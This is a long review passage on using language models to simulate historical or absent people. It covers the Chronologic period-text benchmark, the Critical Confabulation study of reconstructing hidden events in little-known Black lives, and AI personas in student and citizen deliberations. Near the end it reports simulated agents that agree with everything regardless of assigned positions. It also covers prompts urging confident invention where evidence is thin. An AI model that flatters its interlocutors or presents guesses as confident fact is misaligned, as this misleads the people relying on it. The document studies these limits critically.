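Underwood and colleagues built *Chronologic* on the finding that people judged answers better by comparing them than by rating each one alone. It contains 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, letters, newspapers, trial records, textbooks and novels. They first drew books at random from Harvard's digitised collection and excluded well-known authors, whose work a model might have memorised. They then added works by under-represented authors, such as the formerly enslaved man mentioned earlier.

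| Type of question | Number | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 359 | Supply a missing phrase or sentence |
| Generation | 273 | Write a short passage or a line of dialogue that suits the source |
| Knowledge | 234 | Give a fact, solve a problem, or recognise that nobody could have known the answer yet |

One knowledge question asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the perspective of a 1924 radio handbook. The correct answer is "insufficient information", because these antennas did not exist until the 1940s.

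Every question comes with a frame, a short description of who is answering. The frame may give only a nationality and a date for a question of fact, but it usually describes the book and its author for a question of opinion. Just "Victorian" would not be enough because, as Underwood and colleagues observe, people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do now.

Their example question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. His Minute of 1835 persuaded the country's British rulers to fund education in English. The frame names a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian army physician, nationalist and historian. In an excerpt on the bookseller Blackwell's page for *History of Education in India*, Basu calls Indians "the pioneers in introducing Western education" and adds that the Hindu College of Calcutta existed long before Macaulay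 wrote his Minute.

One of the wrong answers comes from the report of an 1882 education commission. The colonial Government of India appointed the commission to review the state of education, according to Banglapedia's *Hunter Commission*. The commission wrote that Macaulay's advocacy "turned the scale against the Orientalists", the officials who wanted to keep supporting traditional learning.

Both answers have some support. Banglapedia's *Hindu College* records that the college's two largest donors were Indian, but also that its organisers invited a British chief justice to chair their committee. Modern historians also disagree. *The importance of Macaulay* (2011) discusses an article in which Robert Frykenberg attacked the "myth" that the Minute radically changed policy.

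*Chronologic* counts an answer as right here if Basu could plausibly have given it. The commission's answer is wrong only because the frame names Basu, and Basu's would be wrong if the frame named the commission, so the test does not settle this dispute.

A test for anachronism alone could not distinguish these answers, since both are real prose from the colonial period. A model could likewise pass such a test by answering every question about 1787 in flawless eighteenth-century English, yet give the slaveholder's view each time. Göttlich and colleagues warn that models trained on period texts may reproduce colonial hierarchies.

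### Scoring by likelihood

*Chronologic* has two scoring methods. Likelihood scoring measures how probable a model finds the true answer compared with several distractors, which may be factually wrong, anachronistic or written from a different perspective. It requires access to the model's probabilities, so Underwood and colleagues used it only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The procedure has three steps:

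1. The model receives the frame and the question.
2. The researchers look up the probability the model gives to each token of the true answer, and average the logarithms: score = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | frame, question, earlier tokens), where n is the number of tokens.
3. They do the same for three to seven distractors. The model is right if the true answer scores highest.

The averaging keeps long answers from ranking lower because of their length. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 to the four tokens of the true answer, and 0.6 and 0.1 to the two tokens of a distractor. The distractor is more probable as a whole (0.06 against 0.01), but the true answer is more probable per token (about 0.32 against 0.24), so it ranks higher.

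These are the percentages of questions that some of the models got right:

| Model | Cloze | Constrained generation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base model | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie web, trained on modern text | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

Talkie-1930 led in every category. It got about twice as many cloze and generation questions right as Talkie web, which has the same number of parameters but was trained on modern text, so training on period text helps. Fine-tuning Qwen on 119 period books quadrupled its cloze score but raised its generation score by only five points, which suggests that Qwen learned the period's style better than its viewpoints.

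Even talkie's scores are low. It got one generation question in four right, while guessing would get roughly one in eight to one in four right, depending on the number of distractors. Modern models often did worse than guessing because they assigned higher probabilities to modern-sounding distractors. Talkie also had the best Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong ones. But its score was 0.157, and if the measure averages over the options, as the published values suggest, a model that assigned equal probabilities to five options would score 0.16. Underwood and colleagues say that no model yet provides a firm basis for studying how ideas varied across time or genre in this way.

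### Scoring free answers

In their other method, the model writes its own answer, as a simulated delegate would have to, and another model judges it. For 520 of the simpler questions, the judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compares the answer with the true one, with neither labelled, and the answer passes if the judge rates it at least as good. In trials with known answers, the judge passed 2.7 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 4.2 per cent of right ones.

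The other 346 questions, including all the generation questions, have many possible good answers. For these, the researchers use a Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the results of many contests into ratings, as in chess:

1. Claude Sonnet 5 compares every pair of reference passages, both true answers and distractors, and picks the one that better fits the context. It follows a list of reasons for rejecting an answer, and it sees each pair twice, in both orders.
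2. A program assigns each passage a strength, θ, that best explains the results. The formula for the probability that passage i beats passage j is P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)).
3. The judge compares the new answer with every reference passage, which gives the answer a strength of its own.
4. The researchers subtract the average strength of the true passages from that of the answer and convert the difference to a score between 0 and 1. They set the scale so that a typical true passage scores 0.9.

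One question, drawn from an 1861 text on coastal defence by the US Army engineer J. G. Barnard, is whether rifled guns will replace the army's new smooth-bore guns. Two passages by Barnard had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. An imitation by Claude Opus 5 had 1.34, so the formula gives Barnard's weaker passage only a 51 per cent chance of beating it. GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65, about 4.5 below the average for Barnard's passages, and scored 0.16. It said that both guns would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Underwood and colleagues think this probably lowered its score, because in 1861 nobody could be sure that rifled guns would replace smooth-bores. A simulated delegate of 1787 who treated abolition as only a matter of time would make the same mistake.

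Six people checked the rankings by choosing between pairs of answers. They agreed with each other 67 per cent of the time and with the automated judge's scores 69 per cent of the time, so the judge was about as reliable as another reader. When two models' generation scores differ by ten points, a reader will prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about 55 per cent of the time.

A separate program estimates how well the style fits the target date. The table gives scores out of 100:

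| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Fit to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, conversational | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period books | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
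| GPT-5.4, wrong frames | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

(Underwood and colleagues did not score Anthropic's models, because the judges are Anthropic's own.)

### Why the ranking reverses

Talkie led on likelihood but came far behind the newer commercial models on free answers. The rankings differ partly because the closed commercial models did not take the likelihood test, and partly because the methods measure different abilities. Likelihood scoring rewards a model whose probabilities resemble those of period writing. To write a good free answer, a model must follow complicated instructions, reason about the context and produce one suitable passage, perhaps after a long chain of thought. Talkie is poor at following instructions and often fails even to fill a gap in a sentence.

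More surprisingly, talkie was also worse than most of the newer models at matching the style of a given decade. Its training text covers the whole period, but that does not teach it to distinguish one decade's style from another's. In tests reported in Res Obscura, Breen shifted its poems towards the 1920s or the eighteenth century by changing the tone of his prompt.

These results count against the view in *TimeCapsule* that a model must be ignorant of the present. GPT-4o's poor scores fit that view, but GPT-5.6, which knows far more about the present, scored 46 points higher on generation two years later. Underwood and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could tell an authentic answer from their own failed attempt 71 to 84 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from such self-criticism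 and not from "blinding models to ensure naïveté". If so, a modern model may be the better choice for the delegates as well as for the excluded participants.

Self-criticism still hasn't solved the problem. The best generation score is 71.7, well below the 90 of a typical true passage. Underwood and colleagues describe the output as perceptible pastiche, because models overplay the ways old prose departs from modern norms. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become exaggeratedly pious. Cheng and colleagues measured the same kind of caricature in identity prompts, but of groups rather than a period.

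The row for wrong frames shows how much the models rely on knowing who is speaking. When the researchers shuffled the frames so that GPT-5.4 answered as the wrong person, its generation score fell by nearly 14 points, a significant drop, but it kept most of its score. The questions may have contained enough clues for the model to infer the right context, or much of the score may reflect general period style. In either case, a high score does not prove that a model has understood a particular standpoint.

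### Could the models have memorised the answers?

The texts are public, so a model might have seen them in training. To check, Underwood and colleagues took 60 passages of about 100 words from 16 of the books, removed a fictional or very obscure name from each, and asked four models to fill it in. None of the 240 answers was correct. The researchers then offered the names as multiple-choice options. A model's accuracy in guessing the names from a book had almost no correlation (−0.014) with its accuracy on the benchmark questions about that book.

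This is good evidence that the four models had not memorised the books word for word. The four included GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra or talkie. Memorisation would most easily inflate talkie's likelihood scores, because its developers trained it on books from the same period and may have included some of these.

### People the benchmark leaves out

*Chronologic* reports scores by model and type of question but not by author, so the published results don't show whether models answered worse as Basu or the formerly enslaved man than as a Scottish professor of engineering. A breakdown by author would be easy to produce, but it would not support firm conclusions about individual authors because the benchmark averages between four and five questions per text. The formerly enslaved man's autobiography probably contributes only a handful.

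For some questions, the true answer is an outsider's imitation. One question asks for a line of dialogue by Yealh-neddy, an Indigenous character in an 1892 novel set in Alaska, and the true answer is the line that Carrie Willard, an American writer, gave him. This fairly tests whether a model understands the novel, but a model that matched the line perfectly would have learned how Willard imagined an Indigenous Alaskan speaking. A benchmark built from old texts can therefore reward misportrayal on such questions.

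Published writing over-represents the elite, so Underwood and colleagues say that a model meant to represent people drawn at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different benchmark, which would be very difficult to build. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Poibeau questions whether texts can reveal minds and distinguishes textual, discursive and population-level claims. *Chronologic* can test claims about texts and, through its frames, some claims about how a certain kind of writer argued. Its scores do not support population simulation because it cannot test claims about a population.

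Even Basu and the formerly enslaved man are in the benchmark because someone published their books and a library kept them. Researchers could add more such authors, along with earlier ones, since the benchmark has no questions from before 1831. But the method always needs a true passage, and none exists for someone like William, who appears only in his mother's will. The nearest alternative is to hide a recorded event in a person's life and test whether a model can reconstruct it, but this also depends on a record of the person's life.

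## Filling gaps in the recorded lives of little-known Black figures

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, tested language models on 156 little-known people from a collection of Black writing. They hid one event at a time from each person's recorded life and asked the models to supply it. They took the idea from critical fabulation, the practice of openly imagining what archival fragments leave out. Saidiya Hartman, who named the practice, set limits on it that their version mostly drops.

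### Two girls on the Recovery

In 1792 a court tried John Kimber, captain of the slave ship Recovery, for murdering two enslaved girls. The ship's surgeon testified that Kimber had flogged one of them severely for several days. The other came up only in cross-examination, when Kimber's lawyer asked whether there had been a girl named Venus in the same state. The surgeon said there had been a girl of that name, but he did not say he knew her to be in the same state. The jury acquitted Kimber of the first killing, and then of the second because nobody had offered further evidence for it. According to *Venus in Two Acts* (Hartman, 2008), the court heard almost nothing else about Venus.

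Most records of enslaved women are like this one. Hartman works from ledgers, captains' logs, surgeons' journals and the diary of a Jamaican overseer who noted his rapes in Latin. These sources record what other people did to the women but almost nothing of what the women thought. There is no surviving autobiography by a woman who endured the Middle Passage, the voyage of captives across the Atlantic.

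Hartman had given Venus two sentences in an earlier book. In the essay, she imagines the two girls as friends, one cradling the other as she dies, and then retracts the scene. She writes that she had wanted to console herself but had no basis for the scene in the records.

She takes the events in the record, rearranges them and retells them from points of view that compete with the official account. She uses archival research and the subjunctive, the grammatical mood for doubts and possibilities, both to tell the story and to stress that it cannot be told. The method allows a writer to imagine what somebody might have said, but it also requires "the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure", and she intends it "not to give voice to the slave". What the captives cried out or kept to themselves should stay partly unintelligible, because turning it into clear speech would misrepresent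 it.

Even with these limits, Hartman doubts that the method succeeds. Her account depends on the same transcripts that treated the girls' deaths as minor, so she thinks it repeats their omissions. It also makes a new demand on the dead girl by requiring her life to teach us something. She concludes that no reading of the archive can bring Venus back. These doubts apply more strongly to a simulated convention, where an enslaved delegate would have to speak clearly, at length and on the organisers' subject.

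### The version for language models

Language models hallucinate, that is, they produce plausible but false statements. Sui and colleagues use "confabulation" for hallucinations that fill a gap with a coherent story, and they propose using this tendency. Their argument is partly practical, because faithful reconstruction takes close reading of dense records, and no scholar can do that for a whole archive. They also share Hartman's objection to treating the survival of documents as a measure of truth, since this favours people whom the archive already documented well.

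But they describe the aim as filling in the gaps, which Hartman's method forbids. They want models to offer several possibilities that fit the evidence, for scholars to assess, which would preserve some of her caution. Their test does not preserve it, because the model must state the exact missing event in one sentence without commentary, and in the main experiment the software always picks the model's most probable words. In one prompt, they cast the model as a historian working for The 1619 Project, the New York Times's account of American slavery, and tell it, when uncertain, to "commit confidently to bold, creative inference". A reader of the resulting sentence could not tell a well-supported inference from a guess.

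### Choosing people whom the model does not know

The source is the Black Writing and Thought Collection, a digital archive of 20,686 documents from the early 1700s to modern times. It includes plays, fiction, interviews, speeches, pamphlets, letters and trial transcripts. Sui and colleagues call the collection mostly unpublished, but they also say that much of it had already appeared in print.

A model trained on the documents could reproduce the missing event from its training data instead of inferring it. The team therefore concentrated on OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers have published the training data. They searched that data for every sentence in the collection and marked a document as seen if they found at least 100 matches. They then removed the 4,499 seen documents, which made up about a fifth of the collection but half of its text.

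They then checked these labels by having OLMo-2 continue the openings of 500 seen and 500 unseen documents. As expected, its continuations resembled the real text more for the seen documents, but only slightly (0.301 versus 0.278 on a scale from 0 to 1). A fixed threshold of 100 matches also suits long documents better than short ones, because a 40-sentence letter that occurs once in the training data could stay below it.

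After dropping folktales, stories and texts in other languages, the researchers selected people in four steps:

1. Software extracted up to 10,000 personal names from the unseen documents.
2. The team kept names that occurred no more than 50 times in those documents and appeared in at least three of them.
3. They searched OLMo-2's training data for each name and kept the 322 that occurred fewer than 100 times.
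4. They removed duplicates and people whom the documents mentioned only in passing, which left 156.

Sui and colleagues call these 156 people "hidden figures" and treat them as stand-ins for the people Hartman writes about. The resemblance is loose, because the rules select for rare names and don't consider a person's race, when they lived or whether anybody kept them out of the record. The rules would also exclude both girls on the Recovery, since "Venus" is far too common a word to pass the third step and the other girl has no name in Hartman's account.

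### Hiding an event and scoring the answer

For each person, OpenAI's model o3 read all the unseen documents that mentioned the name and wrote a timeline of dated events, giving each event one of five types and a one-sentence description of up to 30 words. The median timeline has six events. Three specialists in African American studies checked 30 of the timelines and judged 98.3 per cent of the events correct. But only two-thirds of the timelines included the most important events in the person's story, so the timelines treated as true in this test have gaps that o3 introduced.

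An invented timeline shows the format:

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Clara Whitfield graduates from a teachers' college in Alabama. | Agentive (an action) |
| 1940 | Whitfield teaches at a rural school for Black children. | Role (a job or position) |
| 1943 | (hidden) | Cognitive (a thought or opinion) |
| 1944 | Whitfield resigns and moves to Detroit. | Agentive |
| 1946 | Whitfield works with a tenants' association. | Relational (a tie to others) |

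The fifth type, observational, covers things the person witnessed. Suppose the hidden event is "Whitfield concludes that petitioning the school board for equal pay is useless." A model might answer, "Whitfield decides that factory work in Detroit will pay better than teaching," which is wrong even though it fits everything else in the table. If the 1940 event were hidden instead, "Whitfield works as a schoolteacher in Alabama" would be an easy guess and close enough to count as correct.

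To decide what is close enough, a program called story-emb turns the real event and the model's answer into two lists of numbers, a and b, and compares their directions:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum found by multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) have a similarity of 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6. An answer counts as correct if it scores at least 0.7313.

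To set that threshold, the team relied on one undergraduate studying history, who marked OLMo-2-32B's answers for 30 of the timelines as similar to the real event or different. The team then chose the threshold that best reproduced these marks. This threshold scored 0.805 on a measure that balances false matches and missed matches, where 1 is perfect. The score is probably a little high, because the team used the same marks to choose and assess the threshold. The student reported that a simple yes or no penalised answers that were right except for one critical detail.

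An answer therefore counts as correct if it captures the gist of what o3 wrote about the person. The student was instructed not to judge historical accuracy.

### How well the models did

The team tried seven prompts, a plain one and six that encouraged invention or creativity, each with and without a hint about the type of the hidden event. Most scores were below 50 per cent. These are the percentages of events that some of the models got right:

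| Model | Plain prompt | Plain prompt with hint | Best of 14 settings | Told to answer wrongly, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8 | 38.5 | 58.8 | 24.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 44.9 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.8 | 43.4 | 47.9 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.6 | 46.5 | 56.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 45.4 | 49.1 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5-chat | 51.0 | 55.5 | 59.7 | 41.7 |

The highest score, GPT-5-chat's 59.7 per cent, is the best of 252 combinations of model, prompt and hint, so it makes the method look better than it is. A researcher with a real gap to fill would have no known answers to use in choosing the best prompt. With the same hint, OLMo-2-7B scored from 24.5 to 58.8 per cent depending on the prompt. Its best prompt, the one about The 1619 Project, led the two Gemma 2 models to produce text that the researchers could not read as answers.

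The last column gives scores for answers that models were prompted to make plausible but factually incorrect. GPT-5-chat still scored 41.7 per cent. A model without information about the real event cannot reliably avoid describing it, so some of these answers may be accidentally right. But this score also suggests that a sentence can pass just by describing the sort of thing that happened to such people. The results table has no baseline that would settle this, such as the score of a sentence taken from another person's timeline.

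Sui and colleagues found mixed results from prompts that encourage hallucination, though they conclude that such prompts reliably improve performance. The most dependable one tells the model to consult a document it cannot see, and gives the document's title, collection and year. The title may have helped simply by revealing something about the person. The prompt that asked for wrong answers lowered nearly every model's score.

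The results reduce the concern that the models were recalling facts from their training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-5-chat's training data, but the OLMo-2 models, whose training data was checked, did about as well on average as unchecked models of similar general ability. There are faint signs that memory helped the unchecked models. All of them did best on jobs and positions, the facts most likely to appear in a published biography, while three of the four OLMo-2 models did best on relationships.

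These models date from 2025 or earlier and had to answer without reasoning first. Newer models made large gains on the period questions in *Chronologic*, so they might do better here too.

### Opinions are the hardest events to recover

Accuracy depended strongly on the type of event. These are averages over all the models and prompts:

| Type of event | Correct without hint | Correct with hint | Average |
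|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 42.2% | 47.3% | 44.8% |
| Relational | 39.4% | 43.4% | 41.4% |
| Agentive | 37.0% | 38.5% | 37.8% |
| Observational | 35.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Cognitive | 24.3% | 25.4% | 24.9% |

Sui and colleagues suggest that thoughts and opinions are hard to reconstruct because they are not tied to observable circumstances. In the invented timeline, Whitfield's resignation shows that she had a reason to leave but not which one. The hint that the missing event is an opinion would not help much either, because the model would still have to work out what the opinion was. In the real test, the hint added only about one percentage point.

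This result is serious for simulated deliberation, which consists largely of opinions. Knowing that a man was a sailor in Philadelphia in 1787 helps set up the debate, but including him adds little unless the model can reproduce his opinion of the Constitution. If a model gets each opinion right a quarter of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get three in a row right about once in 64 attempts. The test is also easier than a debate, because it requires only the gist of a single opinion, not the reasons behind it or what the person would have given up to get it.

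A wrong opinion can also misrepresent a person's politics. The invented answer about factory wages turns Whitfield from a teacher who had lost faith in petitions into a worker looking for better pay. The study does not report which wrong opinions the models gave, so it does not show whether they make this particular mistake. This is worth checking, because if models consistently gave people private motives, they would remove the arguments that a deliberation is supposed to recover.

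### The same people defeat every model

Different models failed on many of the same events. The events that every model got right made up 2.2 per cent of the total, while those that at least 15 models missed made up 38.5 per cent. For any two models, the events that both missed were usually 60 to 70 per cent of the events that at least one missed. If each model had missed 60 per cent of events at random, this overlap would have been about 43 per cent (36 per cent missed by both, out of 84 per cent missed by at least one).

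The failures also concentrated on particular people. For about one person in five, every model got at least half of the events wrong. Sui and colleagues found nothing in the collection's metadata to explain who these people were or why they were difficult for the models. They suspect that social and economic position plays a part and leave the question to future work.

For a simulated deliberation, the most important open question is probably why some people were difficult for the models. If those people had unusual lives, models may do well on typical members of a group but badly on those who broke with it. If they were poorer or less educated, a method meant to help excluded people would work worst for the most excluded. Either way, consulting several models offers little protection. A historian might find the pattern quickly by reading the difficult timelines.

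Models were less accurate when they had more evidence about a person. Without the hint, they got 41.4 per cent of events right for the people with the shortest timelines and 34.3 per cent for those with the longest. They also did better on events at the beginning of a timeline (45.0 per cent) than at the end (33.7 per cent). Sui and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy for people with longer timelines to the models' difficulty with long timelines, though longer records may also contain more unusual events.

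### Hidden events and missing events

The researchers hid events that somebody had written down. There are several reasons to expect worse results for real gaps in the archive, where nobody recorded the events or the records have been lost.

Every person in the test appears in at least three documents, and the model sees all the events on the timeline except one. William, the enslaved man or boy in Lucy Buchanan's will, has one known document. Hiding his only recorded event would leave an empty timeline, and a model would have to answer from what it had learned about enslaved people in general. The study has some evidence that answers get worse as records get thinner. OLMo-2-32B's answers were less similar to the real ones when the team hid two neighbouring events instead of one, and less similar still when it hid three.

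The model also receives information that an event is missing, where it belongs and roughly when it happened. Sui and colleagues distinguish these "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns", gaps that nobody has noticed, and tested only the known unknowns. Historians of slavery often face unknown unknowns, because a record with no entry for a person doesn't show how many entries it should have.

Recorded events may also differ in kind from unrecorded ones. Interviews and newspapers might cover a teacher's career but not what she told her sister about the school board. A model's accuracy on questions about her career cannot show how well it would guess that conversation.

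A researcher also can't check the answer. The experiment separates good answers from bad ones by their similarity to a hidden sentence, but a real gap in the record has no such sentence. Even at 60 per cent accuracy, a historian with ten reconstructed events would expect about four to be wrong and wouldn't know which.

A stricter version of the test could narrow some of these differences. Researchers could hide everything from one of a person's documents, or all but one event, and measure how quickly accuracy falls. They could also prompt models to flag when the evidence is too limited to support any answer. These tests would show how much recorded evidence a model needs, though not what happened in an unrecorded conversation.

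The method is easier to defend as a way to generate leads. If a model generates the claim that Whitfield taught at a night school in Detroit, a historian can look for her in the school's records and discard the claim if she isn't there. Sui and colleagues describe a similar role for models as assistants that generate candidates for scholars to investigate. But this works best for jobs and memberships, which leave paperwork, and worst for opinions.

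### Scholars on imagined histories

Kelsey Brod, a doctoral candidate at Duke University, shares the wish behind the project but is unsure of it. In an essay for Project Vox, which publishes work on marginalised philosophers, she described searching for portraits of Nísia Floresta, a nineteenth-century Brazilian philosopher and abolitionist. She typed Floresta's name into the image generator Stable Diffusion and got a generic, airbrushed woman who did not resemble the known portraits. Drawing on Hartman, Brod asked whether an AI could imagine "what could have been", and then why she wanted it to. She suspected that the wish came from a longing for inclusion that no method could satisfy, because the information about Floresta is missing. Her essay appears to predate *Critical Confabulation*, so it responds to the idea rather than the experiment.

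Sui and colleagues cite earlier digital scholarship by Klein and by Jessica Marie Johnson as evidence that critical fabulation is compatible with computing. But computational techniques do not have to fill gaps. Johnson's "null value", for example, marks a story as unrecoverable. A database that recorded Venus's opinions as null would be closer to Hartman's restraint than a model's best guess at them.

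## Simulated stakeholders in a student assembly

Some therapists and businesses use an empty chair to represent a person who isn't there. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool that uses a language model to invent a missing participant during a deliberation and write what that person might say. They tried it with 19 students at a three-day assembly on campus sustainability. This case is easier than Philadelphia because the missing people were alive and nearby.

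### From transcript to persona

The idea came from an earlier student assembly, where participants had to play characters written in advance and struggled to voice their concerns convincingly. The tool gives that job to GPT-4o:

1. Software transcribes the discussion as it happens.
2. GPT-4o receives the transcript and the assembly's theme, and writes biographies of three people whose perspectives are missing. Each has a name, age, gender, income, education, job, political leaning, level of interest in sustainability and personal history.
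3. The delegates choose one of the three. The tool shows them, in the first person, what this persona disagrees with and what the discussion has left out.
4. If the facilitator wants one, GPT-4o also writes a question that the persona might put to an expert.

To represent people missing from the assembly, Fulay and Roy told the model to invent people who were affected by the university's policies but were not undergraduates. They suggested university employees and local residents, and required at least one person with little interest in sustainability. They also told the model not to be "overly polite or positive" and not to mention demographics explicitly. These instructions may reduce the agreeableness and caricature found in other simulations. The model often invented small-business owners and university maintenance staff.

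The tool is meant to identify anyone a discussion has overlooked, including people whom no rule excludes. Business owners, for example, are absent from a student assembly but are not barred from public life.

### An hour at the assembly

The delegates had to recommend policies to help their university reach net-zero emissions by 2026 and a zero-carbon campus by 2050. The organisers paid them but did not select them by lottery, the usual method for citizens' assemblies, so most already cared about the subject. Like-minded groups can become more extreme as they talk. Fulay and Roy cite an experiment in Colorado in which liberals and conservatives discussed politics in separate groups, and the liberals moved left while the conservatives moved right.

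The session with the tool lasted an hour. The delegates split into four groups of four or five and spent 30 minutes drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed what they said. The facilitators then generated the biographies, and each group chose a persona, read its remarks and discussed whether to take its concerns into account.

One persona, a local business owner, objected that "student enthusiasm and idealistic approaches might overlook economic realities" and wanted to hear about partnerships and incentives for businesses like his. The tool also generated questions about how the university could help small businesses without adding to their costs. Two groups put versions of these questions on their lists for the panel, but the delegates left out most of the tool's suggestions.

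The delegates discussed the personas much as they might discuss real people. One defended Tony, a business owner who cared about climate change but "can't afford to care about it" the way students did. Another thought a maintenance worker would know more about where waste occurs than the university's president or its researchers. Some argued with personas who seemed too self-interested.

### What delegates and facilitators said

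Delegates rated the tool 6.16 for sparking discussion about missing perspectives, 5.83 for being engaging and thought-provoking, and 5.61 for usefulness, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. One student described the disagreements and omissions it produced as "blind spots on demand". The four facilitators found the tool quick and easy to use, and one said it made delegates more candid with one another.

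The generated questions scored lowest, at 5.42, because some were too general or already on the group's list. The instructions may be part of the reason, since Fulay and Roy had told GPT-4o to keep the questions "relatively general, not too specific to the background of the stakeholder". That instruction would be easy to change, but a specific objection, such as that a new delivery rule would make Tony lose his morning trade, requires information about actual businesses. Fulay and Roy suggest adding real data, such as input from the community.

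Other complaints were about relying on AI to imagine other people's views. One delegate warned that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for bringing in the people themselves, and proposed that it only list missing points, without characters. Other delegates valued the biographies because they connected an abstract concern to someone who seemed real. A facilitator suggested presenting the exercise as role play, which people already understand.

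The delegate's proposal is only a way of surfacing arguments. The point about costs to small businesses is equally good or bad without Tony. His biography makes it more persuasive but adds no evidence that real owners would make it. A later version of *The Empty Chair* reports that participants and facilitators doubted whether models could accurately portray different groups, especially under-represented ones.

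Fulay and Roy also surveyed the delegates before the assembly and again soon after the activity:

| Attitude | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy for people with different views on sustainability | 5.47 | 6.11 |
| Empathy for people who disagree outright | 4.84 | 5.53 |
| Ability to hear, understand and respect opposing arguments | 5.37 | 6.00 |
| Belief that people who don't prioritise sustainability harm society | 5.32 | 4.89 |

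These changes are encouraging, but Fulay and Roy do not attribute them to the tool, because the delegates had spent much of the day in other discussions and the study had no control group. A better test would compare the tool with ordinary role play, and perhaps with a plain list of objections.

Greater empathy for Tony also doesn't mean that the delegates understood business owners better. If owners worry mainly about rent or parking, for example, the delegates may still have misunderstood them. Fulay and Roy acknowledge that they did not ask business owners or university staff about the remarks. The delegates found the remarks plausible, but they were poorly placed to judge, because the tool was there to supply perspectives they lacked. The trial shows that the remarks opened up discussion, but not that they matched what the absent groups think.

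### Building personas from real opinions

Later work has tried to base the absent person on evidence. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus or Diversity?*, started from a Dutch climate survey of more than 12,000 people. A program grouped the respondents by background, attitudes and arguments, and a language model wrote a persona for each group. During an online discussion, the AI picked the persona most clearly missing from the chat and presented that persona's objections, with supporting evidence from a collection of documents.

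Sixteen master's students, in groups of four, discussed two disputed policies: offshore wind farms and compulsory home energy improvements such as insulation. Each group had one session with personas representing missing stakeholders and another with an AI that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. The AI intervened after every two and a half minutes of chat. Most groups' average views became more moderate in the sessions with personas, whereas two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned in the sessions with the consensus-seeking AI. Students also rated the personas higher for balancing the arguments (5.17 against 3.98).

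Xia and colleagues call these results descriptive, not conclusive, because four groups are too few to establish an effect. The trial also can't separate the effect of the persona from that of the counterarguments, though the students' ratings suggest that the counterarguments mattered more. The personas did not increase respect or empathy for other opinions, which is a further reason to doubt that Tony caused the rise in empathy at the student assembly.

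The quality of the source material made a large difference in a Rotterdam study. For *Filling the Empty Chair*, a master's thesis at Delft, Blom (2025) built "digital representatives" of residents and had civil servants discuss policy with them. Representatives built from detailed interviews preserved nuance and influenced the discussion, while those built from typical municipal documents were inadequate. Blom had instructed the model to represent residents authentically, but the instruction couldn't restore details missing from the documents. In one housing project, for example, officials had reduced children's detailed views to three general recommendations.

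This is a problem for historical simulation, because official documents are often all that survives about excluded people. Blom's better material also had a gap, because he recruited interviewees through his own social network. Part of the problem he set out to address was low turnout, which was only 21 per cent in one Rotterdam neighbourhood.

*Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, Veri's paper for the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR), models agents on how people argued in real citizens' assemblies. It tests whether the agents reproduce those patterns of reasoning and can supply perspectives that a small assembly lacks. The paper builds on discursive representation, the idea behind Dryzek and Niemeyer's "Chamber of Discourses". The published abstract gives no results, but the design has an advantage over *The Empty Chair* because researchers can compare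 an agent's arguments with a real speaker's. Since those speakers took part in their assemblies, even a close match would not show how well a model can imitate someone who was excluded.

### How hard the absent person argues

A simulated opponent is of little use if it gives in. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) tested group discussions in which AI characters represented ethical positions, such as an ethics of care or of duty. Participants rated human peers more highly than any of the characters. The characters seemed to them to agree with everything, regardless of their assigned positions, which made the characters less useful as the discussion went on. But participants found an objection from an AI less upsetting than one from a person, which could help with a subject like slavery.

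Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, met the same problem in 1,000 simulated policy debates. The agents agreed so readily that every debate ended at the earliest possible round. To create real conflict, the researchers had agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. They measured an agent's influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one its persona wanted:

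similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

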